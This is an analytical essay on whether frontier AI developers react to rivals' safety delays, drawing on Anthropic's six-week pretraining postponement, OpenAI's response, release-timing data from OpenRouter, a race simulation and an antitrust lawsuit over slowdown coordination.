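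After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic released two new models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but put off training the next one. The releases could be evidence that rivals exploit a delay, and the postponement could be evidence against that, although Anthropic may have made both decisions for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, so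 the delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's preferences than OpenAI's pauses are of OpenAI's.

The delay's effect on Anthropic's position in the race is harder to work out. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half the lead. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. 爱范儿 reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

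Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the six-week delay, which recovers some of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length.

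Amodei's figure of six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while the forecasters' figure of two to three days is the delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The forecasters' kind of estimate is more useful to a rival working out how much ground it could gain, but the rival would also want to know when Anthropic's next product will go on sale, which neither figure gives.

A small rule that applies to every model may slow a developer more than a single long delay. Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put such a wait into the AI Futures Project's model and found that it delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous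 model, which is only slightly worse. Rivals can't see whether Anthropic follows this rule, since it concerns what staff do with an unreleased model.

Outsiders can't easily verify the pretraining delay either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later stages, as in any normal cycle. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but it helps less if the company did move the date and would have had little use for the computers in December anyway.

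Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, eleven days after the company listed on the stock market, ABC News reports. Other news may have caused the rise, and one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. But if investors do reward delays, a developer that cared only about its share price would have a reason to announce one, and rivals should infer less from the announcement.

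### What rivals did after November 30

OpenAI published an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, later the same day. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Neither principle commits OpenAI to delaying a particular model, and Downes considers the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

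OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. So the essay is consistent with OpenAI either holding back if everyone else does or carrying on as before.

OpenAI's proposal includes its own measure of intelligence and probably took more than a few hours to prepare, so it may not have been a reply to Anthropic, even though the timing makes it look like one. November 30 was also ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, as 爱范儿 points out, so OpenAI had its own reason to choose that date.

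As of December 5, Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced matching delays. Five days is far too short a time to conclude that they won't. If a rival moved its next training run earlier or later, the effect might not be visible until well into 2027.

The influence may also run from OpenAI to Anthropic. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic could wait partly because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems in the autumn. On this view, Anthropic held back because it had less reason to fear being overtaken, as the reassurance account predicts. The order of events fits, but Amodei gave a different reason, and the order would have been the same if Anthropic had always intended to raise its standards before the next training run.

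Amodei thinks Anthropic influences rivals through hiring. When candidates who value a safety practice accept a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. This mechanism only requires rivals to want the same engineers, whether or not they fear retaliation or trust Anthropic's restraint.

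The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is the recollection of a chief executive whose strategy depends on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care. Mowshowitz also argues that by staying at the front, Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that being ahead helps a company get others to improve their practices but also accelerates the field.

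### What release dates show

Data on many releases could avoid some of the problems of interpreting single cases. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales of model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can easily switch between different companies' models.

A new frontier version, meaning one in the top tenth for capability when it appears, typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of the share it loses in its first year. In the paper's model, a leading developer that stopped releasing while its rivals kept up with the frontier would lose share at a rate of 2.07 log points a year, or about 21 percent of its share in six weeks.

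Rivals would gain much of what the delaying company lost, so on OpenRouter a delayed release helps them more than it threatens them. The figure probably overstates the loss elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. It also doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's delay, since a company can postpone pretraining and still release models it has already trained.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at when the market leader releases its models. Anthropic had the highest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks. Its median frontier release came one week after a rival's, which might suggest that it holds back finished models and releases them in response.

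That median comes from only eight Anthropic releases, and whether one week is short depends on which rival releases are counted. The count behind the median includes 22 frontier releases by other companies, roughly one every five weeks. At that rate, if Anthropic had picked its dates at random, the typical wait since a rival's last release would have been about three and a half weeks. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues count 62 frontier versions over a similar period. If rivals made the same share of those, the typical wait at random would be under two weeks, and a median of one week from eight releases would be unremarkable.

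Even if the pattern is real, a company can't build a frontier model in a week, so it could at most change the launch date of one it had nearly finished. The companies might also release close together because they plan around the same events, such as a large conference or the arrival of new chips. The finding also covers only what the leader does after a rival's release, so it doesn't show how a rival responds when the leader delays a model.

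To study the race itself, Zhang and colleagues simulated two equal developers that decide each month whether to pay for a new release. The cost includes evaluation and safety work.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per developer each year | Typical wait after the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 month |
| 0.6% | 4 | 2 months |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 months |
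| 6% | 1.2 | 5 months |

For costs between 1 and 3 percent, the simulation produced no stable pattern of the kind sought. Where such a pattern did appear, the two developers took turns in the lead and never released in the same month. More expensive safety work would slow both developers in this model, as long as both had to pay for it. But neither developer in the model has a hidden type, so a developer's record can't change what its rival expects. The actual gap of one week is also shorter than any in the table, which suggests the simulation leaves out something about how companies time their launches.

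### Why cause is hard to establish

Few of these events are comparable, so an apparent pattern could be due to chance. If rivals slowed down in half of all months for reasons unrelated to safety acts, they would still slow down after at least four out of five safety acts about 19 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a safety act doubles the chance that a rival delays something in the following month, from 20 to 40 percent. A researcher would need about 80 safety acts, and 80 similar months without one, to have a good chance of detecting even this large effect.

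The companies also experience many of the same shocks. In June, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July and now has 1,386 signatures. A company that slowed down in August might have been responding to either of these, or to its own staff. If two companies slow down after the same shock, one a month later than the other, the second will appear to be following the first.

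It is also hard to tell whether a rival reacted to a delay without knowing its original plans. A rival that releases a model in February has sped up if it had planned on March, slowed down if it had planned on January, and not reacted if it had planned on February all along. Rivals may also learn of a delay before the public does. Anthropic had meant to start pretraining in November and announced the delay on November 30, by which time some competitors could have heard about it from staff or suppliers. If they had, comparing their conduct before and after the announcement would use the wrong date.

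Embedded evaluators could help with this problem. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff might be able to see whether one company changed its internal schedule after the other announced a delay. The companies would have to let METR examine their schedules and publish what it found, but they prefer to keep release schedules confidential.

Developers also choose when to act, often for several reasons. Anthropic announced its delay soon after its stock market debut and METR's report on how much its development had sped up. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Rivals trying to learn from this record, and anyone trying to measure their response, have to separate the voluntary acts from the forced ones.

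### The antitrust suit

Since September, a lawsuit has given developers a legal reason to hide any response to one another. Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors.

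US antitrust law generally lets a company independently decide to follow a rival's example, but competitors may not agree to restrict what they sell. Because such agreements are usually secret, courts look for indirect signs, such as public invitations to act together or conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone. A delay that would hurt a company badly unless its rivals also delayed could fit the second description. Rivals also learn the most from such delays about a developer's willingness to hold back.

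A developer that slowed down because its rival did would therefore be wise to give another reason, or none. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral". That may be accurate, but a careful lawyer would also advise a company to describe them that way. So the lack of any public statement that one developer held back because of another is weak evidence that this never happens.

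The companies have disagreed about how much antitrust law limits their cooperation on safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could clarify how openly developers may make one company's delay depend on another's.
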